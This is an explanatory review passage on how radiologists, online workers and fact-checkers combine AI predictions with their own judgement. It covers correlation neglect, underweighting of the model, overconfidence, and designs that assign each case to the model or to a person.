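| Assumption about radiologists | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| They treat the prediction as independent of their own view | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| They allow for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
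| They also allow for overlap with the patient's other findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version fits far better, and formal tests reject the other two in its favour (*p* < 0.001). In this version, radiologists make both mistakes. They treat the prediction as independent evidence and give it only about a quarter of its full weight.

### How a prediction can make a radiologist worse

An invented case shows how the two mistakes combine. A radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of airspace opacity, which is −2.2 in log-odds. The model's prediction, taken alone, provides evidence of +2 in log-odds. A calibrated prediction of about 56% would provide that much evidence, because the panel found the two main conditions in about 15% of cases.

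However, the model's output is high mainly because of a hazy patch that the radiologist has already examined and judged to be harmless. When such a patch really is an opacity, the model usually gives an even higher probability than this. Given what she knows, the prediction is therefore weak evidence against the finding, worth −0.3. With the estimated weights, she ends up at

0.26 × 2 + 0.88 × (−2.2) = −1.4, or about 20%

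Bayes' rule gives

−2.2 − 0.3 = −2.5, or about 8%

She has doubled her estimate when she should have lowered it slightly. The table separates the two mistakes.

| How she updates | Value she gives the evidence | *b* | *d* | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| Underweights the model only | −0.3 | 0.26 | 1 | 9% |
| Ignores the overlap only | +2 | 1 | 1 | 45% |
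| Makes both mistakes, as estimated | +2 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 20% |

If the radiologist's only mistake were underweighting the model, her estimate would barely change, and it would improve slightly. Her estimate gets worse because she ignores the overlap. If she ignored the overlap and also gave the model full weight, her estimate would move to 45%, so underweighting the model limits her error here. Telling her to trust the model more, without teaching her about the overlap, would make this diagnosis worse.

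Agarwal and colleagues prove in general that a radiologist who gives a model's evidence too little weight misses some useful changes to her recommendations but makes no harmful ones. The proof assumes that she weighs her own evidence correctly and gives the model's evidence some weight between 0 and 1, after allowing for the overlap between the two. Each prediction then moves her estimate in the same direction as Bayes' rule would, but not as far. She changes her recommendation only if her estimate crosses the threshold at which she would order follow-up. If the smaller move crosses it, the full move would too, so every change she makes is one she ought to make.

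Ignoring the overlap can cause harm at any weight, because the update may go in the wrong direction. Overweighting can also cause harm, because too large an update may cross a threshold that the correct update wouldn't reach. However, the estimated *b* is far too low for overweighting to be the explanation.

This argument has a gap, because the proof requires *d* to be exactly 1 and the best-fitting version estimates it at 0.88, with a standard error of only 0.01. A radiologist who discounts her own evidence moves towards 50% whatever the model predicts. In the example, this alone would take her from 10% to about 13%, so it could explain some of the harm to radiologists who were confident that a finding was absent. However, the two versions that allow for overlap also let *d* fall below 1. Their estimates were 1.00 and 1.02, and both versions still fit much worse.

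### Checking the explanation against the cases

The researchers also checked whether predictions made radiologists less accurate in the cases where ignoring the overlap should mislead them. They sorted cases by comparing the evidence the prediction provides alone with the evidence it provides given the radiologist's own view. The table shows how seeing the prediction changed the average error, in percentage points, and what each explanation implies. Negative numbers are improvements.

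| Evidence taken alone | Share of cases | Observed | Correct updating | Underweighting only | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it should be | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

The bottom row is the best evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap. Correct updating and underweighting both imply a clear improvement in these cases, but the radiologists got worse. The explanation that combines underweighting with ignoring the overlap predicts the correct direction in every row.

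It explains the size of these changes less well. In the middle row, which covers more than half of the cases, it implies almost no harm, but the radiologists' error rose by 3.2 points. In the top row, it accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement, and underweighting alone comes closer to the observed figure. Something else must also affect how radiologists use predictions.

Radiologists may raise their estimates readily but be reluctant to lower them, perhaps because they fear being sued for ruling out a disease that turns out to be there. However, the participants did not always report the higher of their own probability and the model's, because on average they lowered their estimates when the model put the chance of a finding below 20%. The predictions also helped them most in that range.

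The estimates are robust to changes in method. The November 2025 revision of the earlier working paper with the same title (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) used a different machine-learning technique and found *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.87. The current version finds the same *b*, and a *d* of 1.07, when it uses all the findings for which the model supplied predictions. The researchers preregistered the experiment, but not this method of estimating and comparing the updating rules.

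The main estimates take the radiologists' unaided probabilities at face value. When the researchers first adjusted these probabilities to match how often the panel found the condition, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, making the two weights nearly equal. Much of the apparent underweighting of the model may therefore be radiologists' overconfidence in their own readings. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fits best by a wide margin, so the evidence that they ignore it is stronger than the evidence that they underweight the model.

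### An expert panel in place of the truth

The five specialists on the panel read the X-rays without the model. If the model detects something that radiologists generally miss, its prediction will differ from the panel's verdict and count as an error, as will the answer of any participant who follows it.

Some of the results change under a different standard. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average view of the other participants, again working without the model, the model beat only 43% of radiologists if those participants had seen the clinical history, and 48% if they had seen only the X-ray. Its advantage over most radiologists therefore depends on treating the Mount Sinai specialists as right when they disagree with the participants, which is a reasonable choice given the specialists' experience.

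The average effect of the predictions also depends on the standard used to measure error. The predictions reduce error by 0.6 points when measured against the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict, but increase it by 1.9 points when measured against other participants who saw only the X-ray. There was no large benefit under any of the alternative standards, and the researchers found broadly the same pattern of help and harm under each.

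The benefit of the clinical history is less robust, because it disappears when the standard comes from participants who hadn't seen the histories. The histories may still be useful, since a standard set without them can't reflect what they reveal. But the panel that marked the participants had seen the histories, so some of the 4.0% improvement may come from giving both groups the same notes.

### An old model and a low-stakes task

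CheXpert dates from 2019, and developers have since trained newer systems on larger collections of images. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), for example, describes a system fine-tuned on 384,208 X-rays and then trained further on hospital data. A better model might give fewer of the uncertain predictions that did harm. But it would also make underweighting more harmful, because radiologists would be discounting better evidence. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

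No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the participants may have tried less hard than they would at work. Two comparisons suggest that this wasn't a serious problem. In designs 1 and 3, the researchers offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a $120 gift card if their answers were close enough to the panel's. The offer made no significant difference to their accuracy or to the effect of the predictions. The participants also agreed with the panel about as often as did the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients.

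Radiologists may treat a model differently after using it for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A flag is closer to a bare label than CheXpert's probabilities are. The radiologists rejected 30% of the positive flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. They did not necessarily become more accurate, since people can also learn to agree with software when it is wrong.

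### Who gains from the predictions

Radiologists in the experiment differed widely in how much weight they gave to the model and to their own judgment. Across the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the predictions. If a hospital could identify these radiologists in advance, it could give the predictions only to them.

Experience doesn't seem to indicate which radiologists will benefit from seeing a model's predictions. Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data for 140 radiologists from designs 1 and 2, and found that years of practice, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. A radiologist's accuracy without the model didn't reliably predict it either.

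For this last result, Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and their improvement on another. Using the same cases to measure both would make weak radiologists seem to benefit most, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a few unaided cases will look unskilled and will probably do better on them the next time, with or without a model.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) used a similar precaution with all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. When he looked at accuracy alone, he also found no significant relationship between radiologists' unaided accuracy and their improvement (*p* = 0.052). He then added a measure of how closely each radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among radiologists with equally close matches, each standard deviation of higher unaided accuracy was associated with 0.69 percentage points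 less improvement. Equally accurate radiologists improved by 0.49 points more, on average, when their confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation more closely.

The radiologists who gained most from the model's predictions tended to make more mistakes than others but have a realistic idea of how many. This makes sense, since they have more to gain from the model and are more likely to know when they need it. But the result is not very secure, because neither relationship was significant in design 1 alone, which supplied most of the radiologists, or in a group of 140 meant to approximate the one that Yu and colleagues studied. We also can't tell from these data whether teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would make the predictions more useful to them.

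Martin reports that radiologists were slightly more accurate with the predictions (90.61%) than without them (90.09%). The main analysis found no improvement, but the two results are compatible because they measure different things. Martin turned each probability into a yes or no at 50% and included many findings that few patients have. Answering "no" to a rare finding is nearly always right, which is also why his accuracy figures are so high.

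### Which cases to give to whom

If most radiologists can't combine the predictions with their own judgement, a hospital might do better to choose between the two. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate who should decide each case. After seeing the model's prediction, the hospital can let the model decide, give the case to a radiologist without the prediction, or give her both. It chooses the option with the lowest value of

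cost of a missed finding × expected decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

Decision loss counts each missed finding as one and each false alarm as a fraction of one. The researchers inferred the fraction from the radiologists' recommendations. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding. The researchers valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient and the model's at nothing. They tried a wide range of dollar values for a missed finding because nobody knows the right one.

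For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, but the share levels off at 51%. In most of these cases, the radiologist should not see the prediction. The allocation with the lowest decision loss produces better decisions than unaided radiologists do and saves $4.90 per case in radiologists' time.

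When the model was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists did better with its prediction than without it, but the model did better still on its own. When its prediction fell in the uncertain middle range, radiologists did better without it. That leaves few cases in which showing a radiologist the prediction is the best choice.

If a radiologist updated correctly and a missed finding cost $10,000, the model would decide only 21% of cases alone, and only because she would have reached the same decision anyway. She would see the prediction in nearly all the other cases. The argument for withholding predictions from radiologists therefore depends on their continuing to make the same mistakes, and this experiment didn't test whether training or long practice could correct those mistakes.

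Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have called for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for dividing work this way that adapts to changes in the cost of a radiologist's time without retraining. They tested it partly on records of radiologists working with AI.

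No hospital tried the allocation as part of the experiment, and it may work less well in practice. It assumes radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they read the cases in the study. But a radiologist who receives only cases that were difficult for the model may realize this and so learn something about the prediction without seeing it. The calculation also treats each finding separately, although an X-ray can show several. If the model can safely rule out an airspace opacity but a radiologist still has to check the same image for a broken rib, the hospital saves little of her time.

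## When expert and model rely on the same evidence

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists updated their predictions as if a model's prediction and their own reading were independent evidence, even though both came from the same X-ray. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. People also make it in simple number puzzles unrelated to medicine or AI.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and the average of A's estimate with each of the other three. The second group knew how the averages were calculated, so they could work out the original four estimates.

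In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The average of these is 9.88, which is too high because A's high estimate contributes to all four. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups' guesses differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting.

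Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (allows fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it completely). In the main experiment, the median score was 0.68 for people who saw the averages and 0.05 for people who saw the original estimates. Most participants who saw the averages scored near 0 or near 1, so few of them were close to the median. Tripling the payment for accuracy made participants spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the bias.

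Everyone had to calculate some of these averages correctly before starting, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result. The bias disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, although the average was then the right answer. It came back when participants saw four messages based on the same two computers, even though one message was still the right answer. It shrank when participants alternated between overlapping and independent estimates and were told to pay attention to which kind they had. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people mainly have trouble noticing the overlap and thinking it through.

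Another experiment suggests that people can make this mistake and still underuse other people's information, a combination similar to the radiologists'. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that participants almost completely ignored the correlation between signals, while also overestimating the precision of their information and undervaluing what they could learn from others' actions.

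A dermatologist has a harder problem than the students in Bonn, who had a full description of the overlap. Nobody tells her which features of a mole led the software to label it "melanoma".

### Cues, overlap, awareness and trust

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when this mistake makes a person less accurate. They break evidence down into cues, such as a mole's ragged border. In the basic version of their analysis, the question has two equally likely answers, all cues are equally informative, and each cue can mislead independently of the others. The person and the AI each add up the log-likelihood ratios of the cues they have.

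A party's capability is the number of cues it has multiplied by the informativeness of each. When it predicts alone, its accuracy is Φ(√(capability/2)). Here √(capability/2) is the ratio of signal to noise, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts that ratio into the probability of being right. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76.0%, and a capability of 0.5 gives 69.1%.

The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Suppose the dermatologist has 20 cues and the software has 10, 9 of which she has too. The overlap is 0.9, and only one of the software's cues is new to her.

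Two more numbers describe how she combines the evidence. Awareness is the fraction of the overlap that she allows for, from 0 (complete correlation neglect) to 1. Trust multiplies the weight that she would otherwise give to the software, so 1 means no discount and 0.5 means she halves it. If *h* is her capability, *m* is the software's, and *k* is awareness × overlap, the weights are

weight on her own evidence = (*h* − *mk*) / (*h* − *mk*²)

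weight on the software's evidence = trust × *h*(1 − *k*) / (*h* − *mk*²)

If her capability is 1 and the software's is 0.5, full awareness and full trust give weights of 0.92 and 0.17. If she ignores the overlap, *k* is zero and both weights are 1.

The framework assumes that the model's output shows the full strength of its evidence. A label shows only which way the evidence points, so the exact figures that follow apply to a predicted probability. An expert who sees only a label can still count shared evidence twice.

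### How a weak model lowers accuracy

If the dermatologist trusts the software fully and ignores the overlap, she adds its total to hers. She counts the nine shared cues twice, and her other 11 cues and the software's one new cue once each. In general, the accuracy of someone who ignores the overlap is

Φ((*h* + *tm*) / √(2*h* + 2*t*(*t* + 2λ)*m*))

where *t* is trust and λ is the overlap. Here that is Φ(1.5/√4.8), or 75.3%, compared with 76.0% without the software.

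Doubling the weight of the nine shared cues makes it harder for the rest of her evidence to outweigh them when they favor the wrong answer. It helps less often when they favor the right one, because she would usually have been right anyway. One new cue isn't enough to make up for this.

She had little to gain, since the best possible weights would have raised her accuracy only to 76.1%. If the overlap were 0.3, equally capable software would raise her accuracy to 78.5%, even though she would still ignore the overlap.

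The next table keeps the overlap at 0.9 and trust at 1, and changes only the software's capability.

| Software's capability | Dermatologist alone | Software alone | Together | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 69.1% | 75.3% | Dermatologist alone |
| 0.9 | 76.0% | 74.9% | 76.3% | Both together |
| 1.1 | 76.0% | 77.1% | 76.9% | Software alone |

Kong and colleagues call these three regions impairment, complementarity and automation. For someone who ignores the overlap, the software starts to help when its capability exceeds

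*h* × (*t* + 2λ − 2) / *t*

In this case the threshold is 0.8, so the software has to reach 80% of her capability before it helps her. Above about 1.07, the software is more accurate alone than with her. Improving very weak software can also make her less accurate. As its capability rises from zero to about 0.29, her accuracy falls to 75.1%, because she has more evidence to double-count.

The range in which the two do best together narrows as the overlap grows, and it shrinks to a single point when she also has every cue the software uses. At full trust, there is no impairment region when the overlap is 0.5 or less, so even weak software helps a little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, presents a model with no separate measure of trust. That model implies that when overlap is high enough, giving a person AI assistance is never the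 best option, however capable the AI is.

The losses in the table come from how the dermatologist uses the software's evidence, since weighing it correctly would avoid them.

### Why some distrust can help

Suppose the dermatologist still ignores the overlap but distrusts the software and gives it only a quarter of full weight. Her distrust offsets most of the damage from ignoring the overlap. The shared cues now count 1.25 times instead of twice, and her accuracy is 76.1%, almost exactly what the best weights would achieve. The capability at which the software starts to help her falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

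When the software is more capable, the same distrust makes her waste good evidence. At an overlap of 0.5, if she trusts the software fully, it does better without her once its capability reaches 1.62. If she halves its weight, that threshold falls to 1.41. The best level of trust therefore depends on the software's capability and on how much its evidence overlaps with hers.

### Online workers with a chatbot

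Kong and colleagues applied the framework to ChatBench, a public dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and said how confident they were, then saw a response from one of two chatbots, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all from cases where the chatbot chose a single option. The chatbot's response could include its reasoning as well as the option it chose.

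The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with a chatbot's help. Workers who used GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, less often than GPT-4o alone (88.4%). Workers who used Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Workers responded to right and wrong answers in much the same way with either chatbot, so GPT-4o helped more mostly because it was right more often.

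The researchers estimated trust at 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), which means that workers gave the chatbot's evidence about a quarter of the rational weight. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence by how often the chatbot got the same question right in up to 50 attempts, but each worker saw only one response and couldn't have known that record. In 62% of the pairs, the chatbot had been right every time or wrong every time, and the calculation assumes that the worker should then have been nearly certain.

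The same problem affects a simulation of better-calibrated trust. Whenever the worker and the chatbot disagreed, a statistical rule chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the chatbot in 92% of disagreements, while the workers had followed it in 70%. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points to 87.7%, slightly less than the workers would have scored by copying GPT-4o every time.

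With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues say this is because the workers could read the response and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only how well Llama usually did on the question. Judging the reasoning matters more when a chatbot is often wrong, because there are more bad answers to catch. With GPT-4o, a rule that nearly always agrees with the chatbot can do well without taking the reasoning into account.

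### Do people ignore the overlap completely?

Complete neglect of overlap best fit the radiologists' behavior, but Kong and colleagues reject that explanation for the online workers. Their evidence about whether the workers were aware of the overlap is weak, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

Kong and colleagues estimated overlap and awareness in two ways. Their preferred method estimates overlap from how the chatbot's record on each question varies with the accuracy of people working alone. It gives overlaps of only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and an awareness of 1. The other method infers both from the workers' behavior and gives overlaps of 0.48 and 0.37, with an awareness of 0.315. The researchers acknowledge that the data don't determine awareness precisely, but say the data decisively rule out zero.

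Their most striking evidence for this is that the second method fits 141 times worse when awareness is set to zero. However, that method uses four unknowns to match four estimated weights. Setting awareness to zero removes the overlaps from the equations and leaves only trust to match all four weights, so a much worse fit is unsurprising. The method's overlap estimates are also impossible under the framework. For GPT-4o, they imply a capability of about 0.97 for the shared evidence but only about 0.4 for all of the workers' evidence. A separate test for some awareness only just reaches significance (*p* = 0.048).

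Agarwal and colleagues had a better chance of detecting neglect, because the radiologists and the model looked at the same image and their judgments were highly correlated even among patients with the same correct diagnosis. If the preferred estimates for ChatBench are right, the workers had little shared evidence to double-count. The estimated overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics (where people and chatbots may use the same standard steps), 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

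The formats also differed. The radiologists saw a probability without reasons, so they couldn't tell whether it was high because of a patch they had already dismissed. A chatbot's written answer can show a worker that it used the same formula she did. Drawing attention to the overlap helped in Bonn, so written reasoning might help too, but neither study tested this. Comparing professional radiologists with online workers also can't show whether expertise matters, because the tasks and formats were so different.

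Agarwal and colleagues also didn't test whether radiologists might allow for only part of the overlap, whereas Kong and colleagues' method allows for any degree of awareness. Both groups' results could therefore reflect partial awareness, or a mixture of people who notice the overlap and people who don't, as in Bonn. Kong and colleagues point out that their method would also work on the radiologists' data, which would at least put both groups on the same scale.

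### Training models to supply what people lack

Developers could also reduce double counting by changing the model. In Kong and colleagues' framework, reducing the overlap between the model's evidence and the expert's always helps someone who ignores that overlap, even if the model becomes no more accurate. Making a model bigger may not reduce the overlap. If a larger model picks up more cues at random from the same pool, the expected share of its cues that the expert already has stays the same.

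In a reanalysis of four tasks in which people saw a classifier's confidence, Guo and colleagues' measure of what a model adds to people's own judgments also predicted how much people improved. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a person who either accepts a model's recommendation or solves the problem herself. The researchers trained models to maximize the person and model's joint expected score instead of the model's own accuracy. The score included a penalty for the person's checking. This training raised the joint score on several real datasets, and the most accurate model did not always produce the highest joint score.

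*Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) describes training a model together with a rule for when to consult a person, using recorded human answers to simulate the consultations. Training could then focus the model on the cases it would have to handle without a person. The model's errors came to differ from people's in ways that the system could use. This use of complementary training is different because the rule determines when to consult the person, and the system doesn't depend on her weighing the model's label against her own view.

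A model trained to fill the gaps in an expert's knowledge may be less useful to her on other cases. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes adding a second model, trained to agree with her, and switching between the two case by case.

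## Overconfidence in one's own judgement

An expert who judges a model's accuracy correctly can still reject too many of its labels because she overrates her own accuracy. Suppose the dermatologist feels 90% sure that a mole is benign, but is right about only 70% of the moles she feels this sure about. The software labels the mole "melanoma". She knows the software is right 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers. Starting from a 90% chance that the mole is benign, she puts the chance of melanoma at 39% and keeps her answer. If she had started from 70%, she would have put the chance of melanoma at 71% and switched.

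In log-odds, the dermatologist gives the label its full weight but gives her own evidence 2.6 times the weight it should have. A colleague who distrusted the software, and so gave the label only 39% of its proper weight while judging her own evidence correctly, would make the same decision. That colleague should learn how good the software is, while the dermatologist already knows this and should learn how often she is wrong.

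People discount advice from other people too. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave an adviser's opinion less weight than their own, and called this egocentric discounting. They argued that a person knows the reasons for her own opinion but can't see the adviser's, so her own seems better supported, even if she isn't overconfident. Missing reasons should make people respond too weakly to the advice, whereas overconfidence should make them respond too strongly to their own evidence. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a final answer of "benign" or "melanoma", but they might be able to if people state probabilities.

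### Checking facts with a model's help

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to separate them in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia articles. For each statement, participants saw a model's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then set their own probability on a slider. The researchers counted anything above 50% as an answer of "true". Participants saw the correct answer after each statement.

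The probabilities came from GPT-4o, which had no internet access and was a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. The researchers asked it "True or False" about each statement, compared the probabilities it assigned to the two words, and calibrated the results against the correct answers. Participants learned that the probabilities were calibrated and answered questions to check that they had understood. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that grew with the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

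Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the model alone (73.3%). But they did worse than the model where it was confident and better where it was unsure.

| Model's probability that the statement is true | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy of following the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

Whenever the model's probability was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better by copying it. They could see this probability, so they must have given it too little weight compared with their own views.

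They were also too sure of their answers. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Some of these apparent errors come from mistakes in the database. When the researchers checked 50 statements, they disagreed with three of the official answers and could not settle three others. But mistakes at that rate are too rare to explain the 29%.

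The researchers measured how much accuracy participants lost through faulty updating by building a statistical rule that guessed the truth from the participant's final probability and the model's probability together. The rule was right 75.3% of the time, while participants in the same data were right 73.3% of the time. Someone who updated correctly would do at least as well as the rule, because she would have all the information it used. Faulty updating therefore caused at least 7.7% of participants' errors. The true share could be higher, because participants may have known things that their answers didn't reflect.

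### Telling overconfidence from distrust

These results could still come from either cause. To separate the two causes, the researchers measured how strong participants' own evidence was in a second stage with 2,000 new participants. Each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five designs. In one design, participants saw the model's probability for each statement, and in another they saw only the share of all statements that were true, about 65%.

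The researchers used answers given without the model to measure what people could find out for themselves. They rescaled these answers to match how often the statements were true. For instance, if statements that people rated 90% likely were true only 75% of the time, an answer of 90% counted as evidence for a 75% probability. The researchers then estimated how this evidence varied with the truth of the statement, the model's hidden probability and the participant's effort. They used these estimates to work out what evidence participants would have had in the design that showed the model's probability.

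No participant judged the same statement twice, so the researchers matched evidence to final answers by rank. They assumed that, among statements with the same model probability, stronger evidence for "true" led to a higher final answer. For example, they paired evidence at the 80th percentile with the answer at the 80th percentile. From these pairs, they derived a rule for how people turned their own evidence and the model's probability into a final answer, and compared it with the correct rule.

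Participants gave far too much weight to their own evidence. They gave slightly too little to the model's probability, which the researchers call AI neglect. Correcting only the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting only the neglect and 2.2 for fully correct updating.

The researchers also fitted a simple equation like the one in the radiologist study, where correct updating from independent evidence gives both sources a weight of 1. Participants gave the model a weight of 0.8 and themselves a weight of 1.6. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a participant's own search makes a statement 70% likely to be true, and the model puts it at 25%. The correct answer is 44%, but with these weights she reaches 62% and answers "true". Correcting only the model's weight would lower her estimate to 56%, while correcting only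 her own would lower it to 49% and change her answer to "false".

Participants gave the probabilities nearly the weight they deserved, even though they saw no reasons for them. There was therefore little underweighting for Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation to account for in this experiment. Missing reasons may matter more for a doctor using unfamiliar software, since these participants knew that the probabilities were calibrated and could check them against the correct answer every time.

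The case for overconfidence is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction attributes the under-response "almost entirely" to overconfidence, but the detailed results also show some neglect. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and it assumes that everyone updates the same way.

The overconfidence explanation also depends on taking the stated probabilities literally. Some people may push the slider towards the ends whatever their evidence, which would inflate both weights by the same factor. If everyone stretched their answers by a factor of 1.6, the real weights would be 0.5 for the model and 1 for themselves, so participants would be neglecting the model's prediction but not overconfident in their own judgement. The payment scheme rewarded honest probabilities, so stretching answers this much would have cost participants money, but they may not have realized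 it.

### Less effort when the model is confident

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave it a 100% probability of being true than when the model gave it 50%. Some of those statements may have been easier, so the comparison between the two designs in the second stage is more informative. Showing participants the model's probability cut the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements for which they clicked the search link from 42% to 37%. It saved seven seconds per statement when the probability was above 75%, and one second when it was between 25% and 75%.

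Giving less attention to statements where the model is confident is a sensible way to save effort, and it did little harm. The researchers estimate that the accuracy participants could have reached from their own evidence alone fell by only 0.1 points overall, though it fell by 2.7 points on statements the model rated below 25%. Reduced attention can be a more serious problem when people accept a model's mistakes, but it explains very little of the accuracy lost here.

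### Five ways to divide the work

The second stage also tested whether a different division of work could avoid these losses. The researchers assumed that a participant's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on how the designers chose which cases to show her. The first stage had measured accuracy at every probability, so they could predict the results of designs they had not tried.

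| Who decides | What the person sees | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model when confident, otherwise a person | The model's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model when confident, otherwise a person | Only the average for the cases left to people, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Always a person | The model's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Always a person | One of three values: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
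| Always a person | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

In the best design, the model decides alone when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, so participants can't overrule it where they would usually be wrong. This design was 1.6 points more accurate than the model alone, so people contributed something. But on the statements left to them, seeing the model's probability made almost no difference. The first two rows differ by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing who should decide, rather than from people combining the model's evidence with their own.

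If a person must make every decision, the model helps much more, adding 3.5 points. Participants did just as well when given one of three possible values as when given the exact probability.

The predictions were furthest off in the bottom row, where participants did 1.6 points better than predicted. This is probably because statements the model is confident about are also slightly easier for people, even when they can't see the model's probability. This breaks the assumption behind the predictions, but too little to change the order of the designs in any important way.

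Designers might instead try to offset overconfidence by exaggerating the model's probabilities, such as by showing 100% whenever the actual probability is at least 75%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this could raise accuracy to 74.7% if participants kept believing the numbers. Once participants learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the accuracy achieved with unaltered probabilities. They did not test this on people.

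They also projected results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. With web search, Sol was right 86.4% of the time. The best design would still send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, 3.4 percentage points below Sol's own. Giving people the final say would therefore reduce accuracy more with the better model, because they would be overruling better advice.

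The projection assumes that people would treat a probability from Sol as they treated the same probability from GPT-4o, although a model's reputation might change that. Sol's accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 supposed errors that the researchers examined.

### Why the radiologists looked different

Two of the three researchers had also worked on the radiologist experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues interpreted in the opposite way. The radiologists gave their own evidence nearly full weight and the model's only about a quarter. People in both experiments underweighted the model relative to themselves, but the radiologists seem to have done so because they underrated the model, while participants in the other experiment seem to have overrated themselves.

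The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is plausible, since a radiologist has years of practice in her own task and the online participants had five trial statements. However, Kong and colleagues' online workers, who were not professionals, also seemed to give a chatbot's evidence too little weight.

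Professionals don't always know their own accuracy either. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Miller and colleagues that found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and accuracy. In a survey described in AuntMinnie's *Are rads overconfident in their mammography skills?*, 96% of participating radiologists received audit reports on their work, but these reports didn't seem to fully inform their sense of how well they performed.

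A difference in method may explain part of the contrast. The main radiologist analysis measures each radiologist's own evidence by her unaided answer. Suppose her evidence is worth 70%, but she says 90%. If she then sees a prediction that adds no information, she will say 90% again. Because both answers are exaggerated by the same amount, this analysis would give her a weight of 1 on her own evidence and detect no overconfidence. The fact-checking analysis would first rescale her unaided answer to 70%, and so give her a weight of 2.6. But Agarwal and colleagues report that rescaling the unaided answers does not substantially change their results in the radiologist study, so the method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

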